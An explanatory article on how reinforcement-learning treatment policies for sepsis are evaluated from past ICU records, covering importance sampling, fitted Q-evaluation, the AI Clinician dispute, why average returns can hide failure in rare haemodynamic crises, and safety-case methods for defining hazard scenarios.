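# Validating learned treatment policies for rare, critical patient states

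## Learned treatment policies and how they are judged from past records

A learned treatment policy is a rule that a computer program derives from the records of earlier patients. It takes a description of a patient's current condition and recommends a treatment. Researchers have built such policies for controlling blood sugar, for taking patients off breathing machines and, most often, for setting drug doses in intensive care. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the previous ten years of work and found 21 studies, 16 of them about dosing. Few such policies have guided the care of real patients, so the case for them rests almost entirely on calculations from old records. Sepsis has been the most common test case.

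### Sepsis, shock and the minutes of a crisis

*Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international guideline, defines sepsis as "life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection" and reports about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Sepsis is dangerous partly because the muscle in blood vessel walls relaxes, which widens the vessels and lowers the pressure that drives blood through the organs. Clinicians track this pressure using the mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg).

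Septic shock is the severe form of sepsis, in which the circulation fails. Under the working criteria in *Early biomarkers for predicting sepsis-induced shock*, a patient has septic shock if, despite adequate fluid, she needs a vasopressor (a drug that narrows blood vessels) to keep her MAP at 65 mmHg or more and her blood lactate exceeds 2 mmol/L. Lactate builds up when tissues run short of oxygen. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital.

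Doctors raise blood pressure mainly with intravenous fluid, which fills the vessels, and vasopressors, which tighten them. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's online *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* suggest giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient. If the pressure stays low, vasopressors follow, with norepinephrine as the first choice. The initial target is a MAP of 65, or 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 and over. The guideline panel rates the evidence for the fluid volume as low-certainty, and the right balance between the two treatments remains unsettled. Too much fluid can swell the tissues and strain the lungs and heart, but the recent trials reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) found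 no difference in deaths between sparing and generous use. This uncertainty attracts people to the idea of learning the doses from data.

A haemodynamic crisis, a sudden failure of blood pressure and flow, unfolds over a much shorter time than a hospital stay. For example, a patient's blood pressure may depend on a norepinephrine drip. *Incidence of hypotension according to the discontinuation order of vasopressors* (Freebairn and Hollander, 2019) cites a half-life for the drug of 2 to 6.8 minutes. If the drip stops, even at the slow end of that range, half the drug is gone within seven minutes and nearly nine tenths within twenty.

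Something close to this happens in routine care, because the syringes are small and nurses must replace them several times a day. *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps* (Cour, Bénet and colleagues, 2016) followed 764 such changes in 118 patients. In 15% of them, the MAP moved by more than a quarter within half an hour. Most of these swings were upward, but 31 were falls, with a median size of 33%. A fall of that size from 67, the median MAP before a change, leaves about 45. No cardiac arrest followed directly, and the study was too small to show whether the swings caused deaths. Pressure can dip even when a change is uneventful. *Modified Quick Change Method for Norepinephrine Syringe Exchange in Critically Ill Patients* (Iwamoto, Kanou and colleagues, 2024) measured pressure every minute in 21 patients and found that the lowest MAP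 in the ten minutes after a change averaged 9 to 11 mm Hg below the starting value, depending on the method.

An unstable patient may turn ashen or mottled, become confused, and have a racing heart. Staff then have minutes to find the cause and correct the dose. The guideline panel allows them to start fluid and a vasopressor together instead of waiting to see how the patient responds to the fluid.

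### A hospital stay as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, has its own terms for these ideas. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain them in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* using sepsis as an example, and this section uses a small invented case of a similar kind.

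A woman arrives in intensive care with a MAP of 54, high lactate and no vasopressor running. These facts, along with others such as her age and other laboratory results, make up her *state*. Every four hours her doctors choose an *action*. Suppose there are only three: give more fluid, start or raise norepinephrine, or change nothing. Her state then changes, partly because of the action and partly because of the disease, and the doctors choose again. Each step has a *reward*, a number for how desirable the immediate result was. In most sepsis work the reward is zero until the stay ends, then +100 if the patient survives and −100 if she dies. This patient survives, so the sum of the rewards over her stay, called her *return*, is +100.

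A *policy* assigns a probability to each action in each state. A policy that puts all the probability on one action in each state is deterministic. Liu and colleagues compare a policy to a clinical protocol that uses far more detail about the individual patient. The *behaviour policy* describes how clinicians treated the recorded patients, and analysts usually have to estimate it from the data. If 100 recorded patients were in the woman's first state and 60 of them received fluid, the estimated probability of giving fluid in that state is 0.6. Clinicians can choose some actions much more often than others. In the records used for *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, averaged over all states, they gave neither fluid nor vasopressor about 25% of the time, and no vasopressor about 85% of the time.

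The *value* of a policy is the expected return from following it, either over all patients or from a particular state onward. If the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, a policy under which 80% of patients live has a value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. Many analysts multiply later rewards by a discount factor, γ, for every step that passes. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) includes this factor in its formal definition of value. When γ is just below 1, survival counts slightly less if the reward for it comes later.

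The whole approach assumes that the state contains everything in the patient's history that matters for the decision. Gottesman and colleagues ask whether, for a vasopressor, the last dose is enough, or whether the state should include the running total or every dose. The state must also contain whatever influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often, so without a good measure of sickness, treatment may appear to increase the risk of death.

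### Why the records must stand in for a trial

A program can learn the board game Go by losing a million games without harming anyone, but sepsis care can't be learned this way. It would also be unsafe to take a finished policy straight to the ward, because reinforcement learning can produce strange rules for reasons unrelated to medicine. For example, Gottesman and colleagues trained a program whose only decision was when to put a patient on a breathing machine, and it recommended this noticeably more often than clinicians did. The program had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but the breathing machine was the only treatment it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the excess disappeared.

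Offline reinforcement learning avoids experiments by using only decisions and outcomes that hospitals have already recorded. These records don't show what would have happened had the doctor acted differently. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) describes the resulting risk that the learning method may assign good results to treatments that do not appear in the data. Several methods therefore keep the policy close to what clinicians did.

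The same obstacle arises in judging the finished policy. The standard way to validate a policy requires running it in its real environment, as Tang (2021) points out in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Here that would mean treating many patients according to the policy and averaging their returns, which a hospital can seldom allow. Researchers instead use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of one policy from the records of patients whom doctors treated under another. It has two basic forms.

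### Importance sampling

Importance sampling keeps the outcomes that really occurred and alters how much each patient counts. A patient whose treatment would have been likelier under the learned policy than under the clinicians' habits counts for more than one, and a patient whose treatment would have been less likely counts for less. The importance weight of a patient is

$$w=\prod_{t=0}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

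where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the recorded treatment at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, $\pi_e$ is the learned policy under evaluation and $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. The estimated value is the average, over all patients, of weight times return.

Suppose that the woman's stay had three decisions, with these probabilities for the treatment she in fact received:

| Step | State | Recorded treatment | Learned policy | Behaviour policy | Ratio |
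|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MAP 54, no vasopressor | More fluid | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | MAP 58 after fluid | Start norepinephrine | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | MAP 66 on norepinephrine | No change | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

Her weight is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.75 = 0.6. She survived, so she adds 0.6 × 100 = 60 to the sum used to calculate the average.

The formula contains no physiology. The probability of her whole course is the product of the chance of each treatment and the chance of her body's response to it. The chances of her responses are the same whichever policy chose the treatments, so they cancel from the ratio. The method's great attraction is therefore that it needs no model of the disease to get the average right, provided there are enough patients, the behaviour probabilities are correct and the doctors had no hidden reasons for their choices.

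"Enough patients" can mean a great many, because each patient's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. The average stay in the data of Gottesman and colleagues had 13 steps, and a ratio of 1.5 at each step gives a weight of about 195, so a single patient can dominate the estimate. A deterministic policy can instead reduce a patient's weight to zero. If the learned policy had always chosen norepinephrine at the woman's first step, the first ratio would have been zero and her entire record would have had no weight, however well the later steps matched. Weighted importance sampling, a common variant, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which introduces some bias but makes the estimates vary less.

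### Fitted Q-evaluation

The second method replaces reweighting with prediction. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced fitted Q-evaluation, which builds up a function $Q(s,a)$: the expected return if a patient in state $s$ receives treatment $a$ now and the learned policy takes over from the next step. It does so by running an ordinary regression again and again. They wrote it in terms of costs and for a policy that picks a single action. With rewards and action probabilities, the form that *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) adopts, round $k$ of the procedure is

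$$Q_k=\arg\min_{f}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(f(s_i,a_i)-\Big[r_i+\gamma\sum_{a}\pi_e(a\mid s_i')\,Q_{k-1}(s_i',a)\Big]\Big)^2$$

Here $i$ indexes every recorded step of every patient, $r_i$ is the reward at that step, $s_i'$ is the state that followed, and $f$ is any function the chosen regression method can produce. The target, in square brackets, is the reward plus the previous round's estimate of later rewards, averaged over the treatments the learned policy would give next. At the last step of a stay, the target is the final reward alone.

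At the woman's second step, her doctors started norepinephrine, the reward was zero, and her MAP reached 66. Suppose that γ is 1 and that the previous round put the expected return from there at 70 for no change, 50 for more norepinephrine and 40 for more fluid. If the learned policy gives these options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the target for her second step is 42 + 15 + 4 = 61. The analyst fits the regression to all such targets at once and starts the next round from the new fit. If the first estimate is zero everywhere, survival or death affects only the estimates for final steps in the first round, and each later round extends its effect one step further back. After the last round, the analyst calculates the policy's value by averaging the estimates over the patients' first states, weighting the options in each state by the learned policy's probabilities.

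Fitted Q-evaluation wastes much less data, because a step contributes even if the doctors departed from the learned policy before or after it. However, it depends on a regression that returns a number for every pairing of state and treatment, including pairings that no patient in the records experienced. Le and colleagues note that, in general, importance weighting is unbiased but often highly variable, while regression-based methods vary much less but can be biased. Tang compared several methods on sepsis policies and found that fitted Q-evaluation ranked the candidates best but took a lot of computing time, though ranking policies correctly is easier than estimating how many patients each would save.

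### The AI Clinician and the MIMIC databases

The best-known learned policy for sepsis comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018), which presented a system for recommending doses of fluid and vasopressor. Its design is still the most important one to understand because later work borrowed its data, time steps and reward.

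Its training records came from MIMIC-III, the third version of the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes it as an anonymised, open-access database of more than 60,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. It holds vital signs, laboratory results, drug doses, severity scores and clinicians' notes. A successor, MIMIC-IV, covers later admissions. Because outside researchers can obtain the data, much of this field has studied the same patients, whose care reflects the practices of one teaching hospital.

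From MIMIC-III the team took 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis and followed each for up to 72 hours, from a day before the estimated onset to two days after. They cut the time into four-hour steps and summarised 48 variables at each step, averaging readings such as heart rate. A clustering method then sorted the results into 750 states. For the actions they divided each treatment into five levels, zero and four bands with equal shares of the recorded doses, which makes 25 combinations:

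| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg per kg per minute, as norepinephrine) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The highest dose level covers a wide range. In the unit that Cour and colleagues studied, the median norepinephrine dose at a syringe change was 0.6, so more than half of those changes would fall into that level.

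The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99. Critics asked why the system took no account of blood pressure during treatment. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They pointed to trials in which better short-term readings accompanied worse long-term survival, and argued that survival is what matters to patients. They conceded more about the four-hour step, calling it "quite coarse" and a compromise between the data available and the ability to follow acute changes.

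The team counted how often each treatment led from one state to another, discarded transitions seen fewer than five times, and computed the treatment with the highest expected return in each state. They repeated this for 500 different clusterings on 80% of the MIMIC-III patients and evaluated the resulting policies on the remaining 20% by weighted importance sampling. They treated each policy as giving its preferred action 99% of the time and the other actions the remaining 1%, so that a record would not be dropped the first time the clinician's treatment differed from the policy's. They chose the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its value. For the final test, they used eRI, a separate American database with 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive-care units, and took death in hospital as the outcome.

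The clinicians' policy had a median estimated value of 56.9 there, and the learned policy 84.5. The learned policy used less fluid on average and more vasopressor, which patients would have received 30% of the time instead of 17%. If one ignores the slight discounting, the two values correspond to survival of roughly 78% and 92%. That is a startling gain from adjusting two treatments, given that the trials comparing sparing with generous fluid use found no difference in deaths, so the estimate needs to be examined before it is accepted. The team wrote in 2019 that the system was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device, since they had evaluated it only on past records.

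## Why a good average return can hide failure in a crisis

A policy can have a high estimated return and still be dangerous in the minutes when a patient's circulation fails. Even a correct estimate can hide this danger, because a few patients in crisis barely change an average over thousands. The estimate can also be wrong, and the usual methods tend to err for the sickest patients in particular.

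### Dilution

Suppose 10,000 patients with sepsis enter intensive care and 1% of them have a haemodynamic crisis. Under the clinicians' care, 20% of patients without a crisis die, as do 50% of those with one. Under a learned policy, deaths fall slightly to 19% among patients without a crisis but rise to 80% among those with one.

| Group | Patients | Deaths under clinicians | Deaths under the policy |
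|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 9,900 | 1,980 | 1,881 |
| Crisis | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,030 | 1,961 |

The policy prevents 99 deaths in the first group and adds 30 in the second. With rewards of +100 and −100 and no discounting, its value is 60.8 and the clinicians' is 59.4, so anyone who compares only the values will prefer the policy. Even if every crisis patient died under the policy, its value would still be higher than the clinicians', with 1,981 deaths in total.

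Test sets are usually smaller than this. In a set of 2,000 patients, 20 have a crisis, and six more of them die under the policy than would under the clinicians. These deaths raise the overall death rate by 0.3 percentage points. The standard error of a death rate near 20%, or its typical chance error, is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 2,000), about 0.9 points. The harm is therefore about a third of the standard error, and an analyst would need about 71,000 patients to make it twice the standard error. Among the 20 crisis patients alone, deaths rise from 50% to 80%, against a standard error of about 11 points. Twenty patients are a poor sample, but the harm is far easier to see in them than in the full 2,000. These calculations assume the analyst can observe what happens under the policy, which old records don't allow.

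Averaging can also hide the dangerous hours within a single stay among the calm ones. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) describes a sepsis policy trained to choose among nine treatments every hour, with a final reward of +15 for survival and −15 for death. In 89% of the recorded states, the best available treatment had an expected return of at least 5, so most states were low-risk by the model's estimates. In healthy states, the nine treatments had nearly equal estimated returns because the next hour's decision could reverse a mistake. The estimates diverged as patients deteriorated, when a wrong choice could do permanent damage. The model was also least certain about these patients, partly because the training data contained few of them.

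Fitted Q-evaluation has the same weakness because its regression counts every recorded step equally. If the average stay lasts 13 steps and 1% of stays include a one-step crisis, only one row of data in 1,300 comes from a crisis. The regression can predict those rows very badly with almost no effect on its total error.

Average returns within broad risk groups can still hide failures in a crisis. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy in which a language model proposes doses and a second model picks among them. The researchers sorted 500 test patients into five groups by predicted risk of death and estimated that the policy beat the clinicians in every group, with the largest gain in the riskiest group. However, each group holds about 100 patients. If 1% of the 500 had a crisis,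 those five people would make up at most 5% of the riskiest group, and a risk score taken at the start of a stay may put a patient who collapses on the second day in a lower group. The estimates also come from fitted Q-evaluation, so they depend on the regression being accurate for the sickest patients.

Policies can rank differently in narrower groups of patients than they do overall. *Position* (Luo, Pan et al., 2024) compared ten policies on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, using nine measures and three reward designs. It evaluated them on the whole test set and on 12 subsets defined by how quickly the patients' risk of death was changing, with five repetitions of each evaluation. The policies that did best overall did not always do best in the subsets.

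### Selection of mild cases

Importance sampling adds a different problem when the policy is deterministic, because a patient's record gets zero weight if even one treatment differs from the policy's choice. The treatments in long, complicated stays rarely all match.

Suppose an ordinary patient stays for four steps, and at each step her doctors give the policy's treatment with probability 0.7. Her whole record matches the policy with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. A crisis patient stays for 13 steps, and her doctors agree with the policy half the time, so her record matches with probability 0.5¹³, or about 1 in 8,200. About 2,400 of the 9,900 ordinary patients in the earlier example would remain, but almost certainly none of the 100 crisis patients would.

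In about 99 of every 100 data sets like this one, no crisis patient matches, so the estimate reflects only the mild patients. In theory the weights correct for this, because a crisis patient who does match has a weight of 2¹³, or 8,192, and stands in for all those who don't. But in the roughly one data set in 100 where this happens, that single patient dominates the result.

Gottesman and colleagues measured the effect in 2018 on 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They split the patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and testing it on the other 3,855. On average, only 25 test patients had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always gave the clinicians' most common treatment left only 167 patients with a weight above zero, with an average stay of six steps, so unusual treatment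 choices were at most a secondary cause.

The team tried four kinds of importance sampling. The two that do not divide by the sum of the weights gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. The third, weighted per-decision importance sampling, ranked a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressor above the learned policy, the clinicians and random treatment. Only patients who had received neither could count towards that policy's score, and they were a low-risk group. The fourth, a weighted doubly robust estimator, uses a model's predictions to reduce noise. It ranked the learned policy above the clinicians, but its estimates shared the model's optimism, and the policy's apparent lead vanished under weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no model.

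Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out the same anomaly in the AI Clinician's published results, where a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 repetitions. They also argued that the main comparison favored the learned policy. A patient who dies despite good care lowers the clinicians' score, which is an average over all patients, but has almost no effect on the learned policy's score if that policy would have treated her differently.

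Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for the no-drug policy "only evaluates the healthiest patients". They argued that their own policy did not benefit in the same way, because it would then mostly have recommended no treatment, whereas it recommended more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. This answers the simplest form of the criticism, that a policy can score well by recommending no treatment, but not the form that Gottesman and colleagues had quantified. A policy can recommend plenty of vasopressor and still owe its score to short stays in which the doctors happened to agree with it. Three members of the AI Clinician team, including Komorowski, co-authored that earlier analysis.

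The team gave the policy's 24 less favoured treatments a combined probability of 1%, but this helps little. Spread evenly, that is about 0.0004 each. If the clinicians were equally likely to give either treatment, a single mismatch cuts a patient's weight to about 1/2,400 of what a match would give. The team also used these estimates to choose among 500 candidate policies. This choice favoured any candidate whose matching patients happened to be mildly ill.

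Later policies have the same problem. Pei and colleagues' policy gives some probability to several treatments in each state, yet its effective sample size (the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information) was 1.9 out of 500. One patient had two thirds of the total weight. A model they trained only to imitate clinicians reached just 2.5, because small differences at each step multiply over a stay. The team reports these figures and describes its values as retrospective estimates that do not establish a change in mortality.

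Researchers still use weighted importance sampling. *EHR-MPC* (2026) includes it for comparison with earlier work, but acknowledges that its estimates vary greatly when the policy and the clinicians differ. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) applies it to 6,928 held-out patients from MIMIC-IV and calculates a confidence interval from 10,000 random resamples of the data. This resampling measures how much the estimate depends on which patients are in the test set. If the weights give patients in crisis no influence on the estimate, resampling can't restore that influence, so the interval may be narrow even when the estimate doesn't reflect how the policy performs in a crisis.

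### Treatments that look good because nobody tried them

The third mechanism can make the policy itself dangerous. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high scores on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a 24-point scale of organ failure. No doctor would accept this advice, but it follows from the data. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the data link aggressive treatment with many deaths. The data included no equally sick patients who went untreated, so there was no evidence of how much worse they would have done. Without that evidence to lower its estimated value, a treatment that doctors rarely or never gave ranked above treatments that many patients had died after receiving.

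When a treatment appears in only a few records, chance can make it look better than it is. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes this pattern in severely ill patients, for whom common treatments have consistently low rewards while rarer ones may have high but noisy estimates. In a hypothetical patient state, 200 patients received aggressive treatment and half survived. Ten other treatments were each given to two patients, and all ten are worse, with a true survival rate of 30%. For each of these treatments, the chance that both patients survived is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The chance that this happened for at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. If it did, a method that picks the highest estimated return will choose one of these worse treatments.

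Requiring at least five patients per treatment is not enough to prevent this. If each of the ten treatments has five patients, there is about an 83% chance that at least one will have three or more survivors and so beat 50%. Its apparent lead will usually be smaller, but any lead is enough to cause the same problem.

Komorowski and colleagues tried to keep the AI Clinician from recommending rare treatments, partly by discarding transitions seen fewer than five times. In their reply to Jeter, they reported that clinicians had given the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. This is some reassurance, but 5% is a low threshold, and in the other 237 states clinicians had given the recommended treatment 5% of the time or less. The count also doesn't show how many of those 237 states were critical.

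Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system from its published description because the original code was not yet available to them. They used 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluid and vasopressors, about 40% of whom had died. The best rebuilt policy had an estimated value of 40, which corresponds to a death rate of about 30%. Yet for one patient, the recommendation was no treatment during much of a 15-hour stretch in which her MAP was often below 65.

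Komorowski and colleagues objected that the rebuilt model was very different from theirs and that a single hand-picked patient proves little. They also pointed out that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a MAP of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which suggests the doctors had a reason that wasn't recorded. These are fair reasons not to judge the AI Clinician by this example. But the example still shows that a policy with a good estimated return can give advice that most intensive-care doctors would want explained, and that the return alone would not reveal this.

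Evaluation often can't catch such a policy, because methods that rely on a fitted model extrapolate in the same way. The sepsis patients in the 2018 study had a death rate of 21%, and Gottesman and colleagues calculated that, with their discount factor of 0.95, this corresponds to a value of about 30. A value of 50 would mean that nobody died. Using the model they had fitted to the training data, they estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, which would require zero deaths and stays of roughly half the usual length.

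Fitted Q-evaluation usually gives more conservative estimates than values read directly off the learned model. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, compared the two in a study of drugs that prevent blood clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Over about 450 training runs, the direct readings were 5 to 131 times higher. But fitted Q-evaluation can still be wrong. When Pei and colleagues used it to evaluate a policy that picks doses at random, the policy scored +0.395 on a scale from −1 to +1, which would mean that about 70% of patients survive random doses of fluid and vasopressor. Their doubly robust estimate for the same policy was −1.5, lower than if every patient had died. A policy modelled on the AI Clinician scored higher than the clinicians under fitted Q-evaluation (0.65 against 0.57), but its doubly robust estimate was −0.52. The team's own policy beat the clinicians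 on both measures. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the doubly robust estimate uses the predictions from fitted Q-evaluation and corrects them with weights that depend on about two patients.

Absurd policies are therefore a useful check on an evaluation method, because if it rates them highly, its high rating of a more plausible policy can't be trusted. Luo and colleagues included several, and some scored well. With a reward based on an early-warning score, weighted importance sampling gave random treatment an estimated average return of −3.84, better than the −4.39 that patients actually averaged under their doctors. A doubly robust estimate ranked always giving the maximum dose second out of ten policies.

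An estimate may also be too high because of how sick the patients were on arrival. In the stroke study, fitted Q-evaluation first showed a small gain over the doctors (p = 0.048). After Rhee subtracted the part of the final reward that the patients' condition on arrival could predict, the gain halved and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that a sepsis policy may even score well by copying doctors who withdraw treatment from dying patients.

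### Plots of mortality against dose difference

Because of these difficulties, some researchers simply plot mortality against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the policy recommends. The curve is typically U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the difference is zero. This pattern alone does not show that patients do best when their doctors follow the policy.

Gottesman and colleagues drew such curves for their learned policy and for two bad ones, random treatment and no treatment. All the curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors the three policies were indistinguishable. The curve for no treatment has this shape because the difference from zero is just the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often.

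The other curves resemble it because of how analysts group the doses. Most recorded doses are small and a few are very large, so bands with equal numbers of doses are narrow at the bottom and very wide at the top. In the AI Clinician's scheme, for example, the two lowest bands above zero cover 1 to 180 mL of fluid. If a patient received 2,000 mL, the difference between the given and recommended doses is 1,820 to 1,999 mL when the policy recommends a dose in either band, and 2,000 mL when it recommends nothing. Her place on the plot therefore depends almost entirely on what her doctors gave her, unless the policy recommends a dose from the top band.

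Four years after the warning, *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still made the argument, citing lower mortality when clinicians' doses were close to its policy's as a sign that following the policy could improve survival. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses a more careful version, a regression of outcomes on the distance between policy and clinician that adjusts for the patient's condition at baseline. The standard methods don't suit this paper because it trains each policy on a different reward, so the policies' values are not comparable. But adjusting for baseline can't fully account for a patient who is stable at first and collapses the next day. Her doses and her risk of death rise together, so any policy that recommended lower doses will seem to have been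 right.

Gottesman and colleagues advised against these plots altogether. They told researchers to always inspect the distribution of the importance weights, to stay close to treatments clinicians had actually given, and to have clinicians check whether the results were plausible. They still wanted researchers to use the records, and compared abandoning them to telling a doctor never to learn from colleagues. But they recommended the more modest goal of finding out which of the decisions doctors already make work best.

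### The case for the average

If the estimates are accurate and dilution is the only remaining problem, there is still a serious argument for judging the policy by its average return. In the invented example, the policy leads to 69 fewer deaths among 10,000 patients, and a death in a crisis is no worse than any other. A patient arriving in intensive care does not know whether she will have a crisis. Her chance of dying is 20.3% under the clinicians and 19.6% under the policy, so she should want the policy if those are the only choices.

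Looking at subgroups also has dangers. An analyst who tests 20 unrelated groups at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one false difference, so someone who dislikes a policy can often find patients whom it seems to harm. Judging crises by blood pressure might also mislead, since Komorowski and colleagues noted that trials of different pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in deaths.

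These points are good reasons to define the crisis group before seeing any results and to count deaths in it as well as pressures, but they don't justify looking at the average alone. Even the policy's overall advantage in the example, 0.7 percentage points, is smaller than the standard error in a test set of 2,000. Relying on the average alone would require a far more precise estimate than a test set of that size can provide.

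The hospital could also use the policy for ordinary patients and leave crises to the clinicians. If the handover works, 1,881 ordinary patients and 50 crisis patients die, 1,931 in all. That is 30 fewer deaths than under the policy alone and 99 fewer than under the clinicians alone, and the arriving patient's risk of death falls to 19.3%. So even someone who cares only about total deaths needs separate figures for crises, because the overall average doesn't show that dividing the work would save more lives.

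## Defining critical states and checking the recommended doses in them

Reporting separate figures for crises requires a written definition of a crisis. An analyst can search for violations of the rule "The policy must not withhold both fluid and vasopressor from a patient whose MAP is below 55", whereas "The policy must be safe in a crisis" is too vague to test. The first rule describes a *hazard scenario*, a defined pairing of a patient condition and a treatment that experts judge dangerous.

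To check a policy against a hazard scenario, the analyst finds every recorded decision at which a patient was in the condition, looks up the policy's recommendation, and counts how often it is the dangerous treatment. The analyst then compares this count with how often clinicians chose that treatment at the same decisions. The woman in the earlier example, with a MAP of 54 and no vasopressor, received fluid, so her doctors avoided the hazard. If the policy recommended giving her nothing, that would count as one hazardous choice.

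The count needs no importance weights or predicted returns because it covers only what the policy recommends, not what would have happened to the patient afterwards. It therefore still works in states where off-policy evaluation fails. However, the judgement of what is dangerous depends entirely on the experts who wrote the scenario.

### AMLAS and safety cases

The main studies of this kind borrow their method from safety engineering. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a procedure for any machine-learning component whose failure could hurt someone, whether in a car, an aircraft or a hospital. It has six stages:

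1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must meet.
2. Translate them into requirements that engineers can test on the model itself.
3. Specify and collect suitable data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it against the requirements.
6. Install it in the wider system and test it there.

If any stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. At each stage the team also writes an argument supported by evidence, and together these make up a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Safety cases are routine in the British nuclear, rail and defence industries, and the National Health Service in England requires them for its computer systems.

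Machine-learning developers often leave their requirements implicit in the data and expect the model to learn them from examples. Hawkins and colleagues warn that this is inadequate for rare events and call for concrete requirements instead. They also want a separate set of verification data, collected by people who are trying to break the model and hidden from the developers, because a developer who sees a failing example can usually train a model to get it right without fixing the general fault behind it.

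AMLAS deals mainly with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to policies and tried it on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of trips, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of trips. In 500 trips from random starting points, it met all three requirements, with 60.8% of trips successful and an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. In 250 trips that began close to the obstacle, success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps. The shortfall in successful trips could be due to chance in a sample of 250, but the time in unsafe zones now exceeded the limit. A hazard scenario in medicine likewise tests a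 policy from a dangerous starting state.

### Listing what can go wrong

Engineers have a systematic way of finding hazards, which originated in chemical plants. They take each step of a process and apply a short list of guidewords to it, asking what would happen if the step were missing, late or wrong. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, did this for vasopressors. Their team of two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers worked through five guidewords:

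| Guideword | Hazard |
|---|---|
| Omission | The patient receives no vasopressor |
| Commission | The patient receives a vasopressor she does not need |
| Incorrect | The drug is wrong; a single dose is wrong; or the dose changes suddenly from one step to the next |
| Late | The vasopressor comes too late |
| Early | None listed |

The team left out "early" because researchers are still studying whether starting vasopressors sooner helps. This is sensible, but it shows a limit of the approach. Experts can only write scenarios for treatments they agree are dangerous, and they disagree about the central question in sepsis care, how to balance fluid and vasopressors. A policy can therefore avoid every listed hazard and still get that balance wrong.

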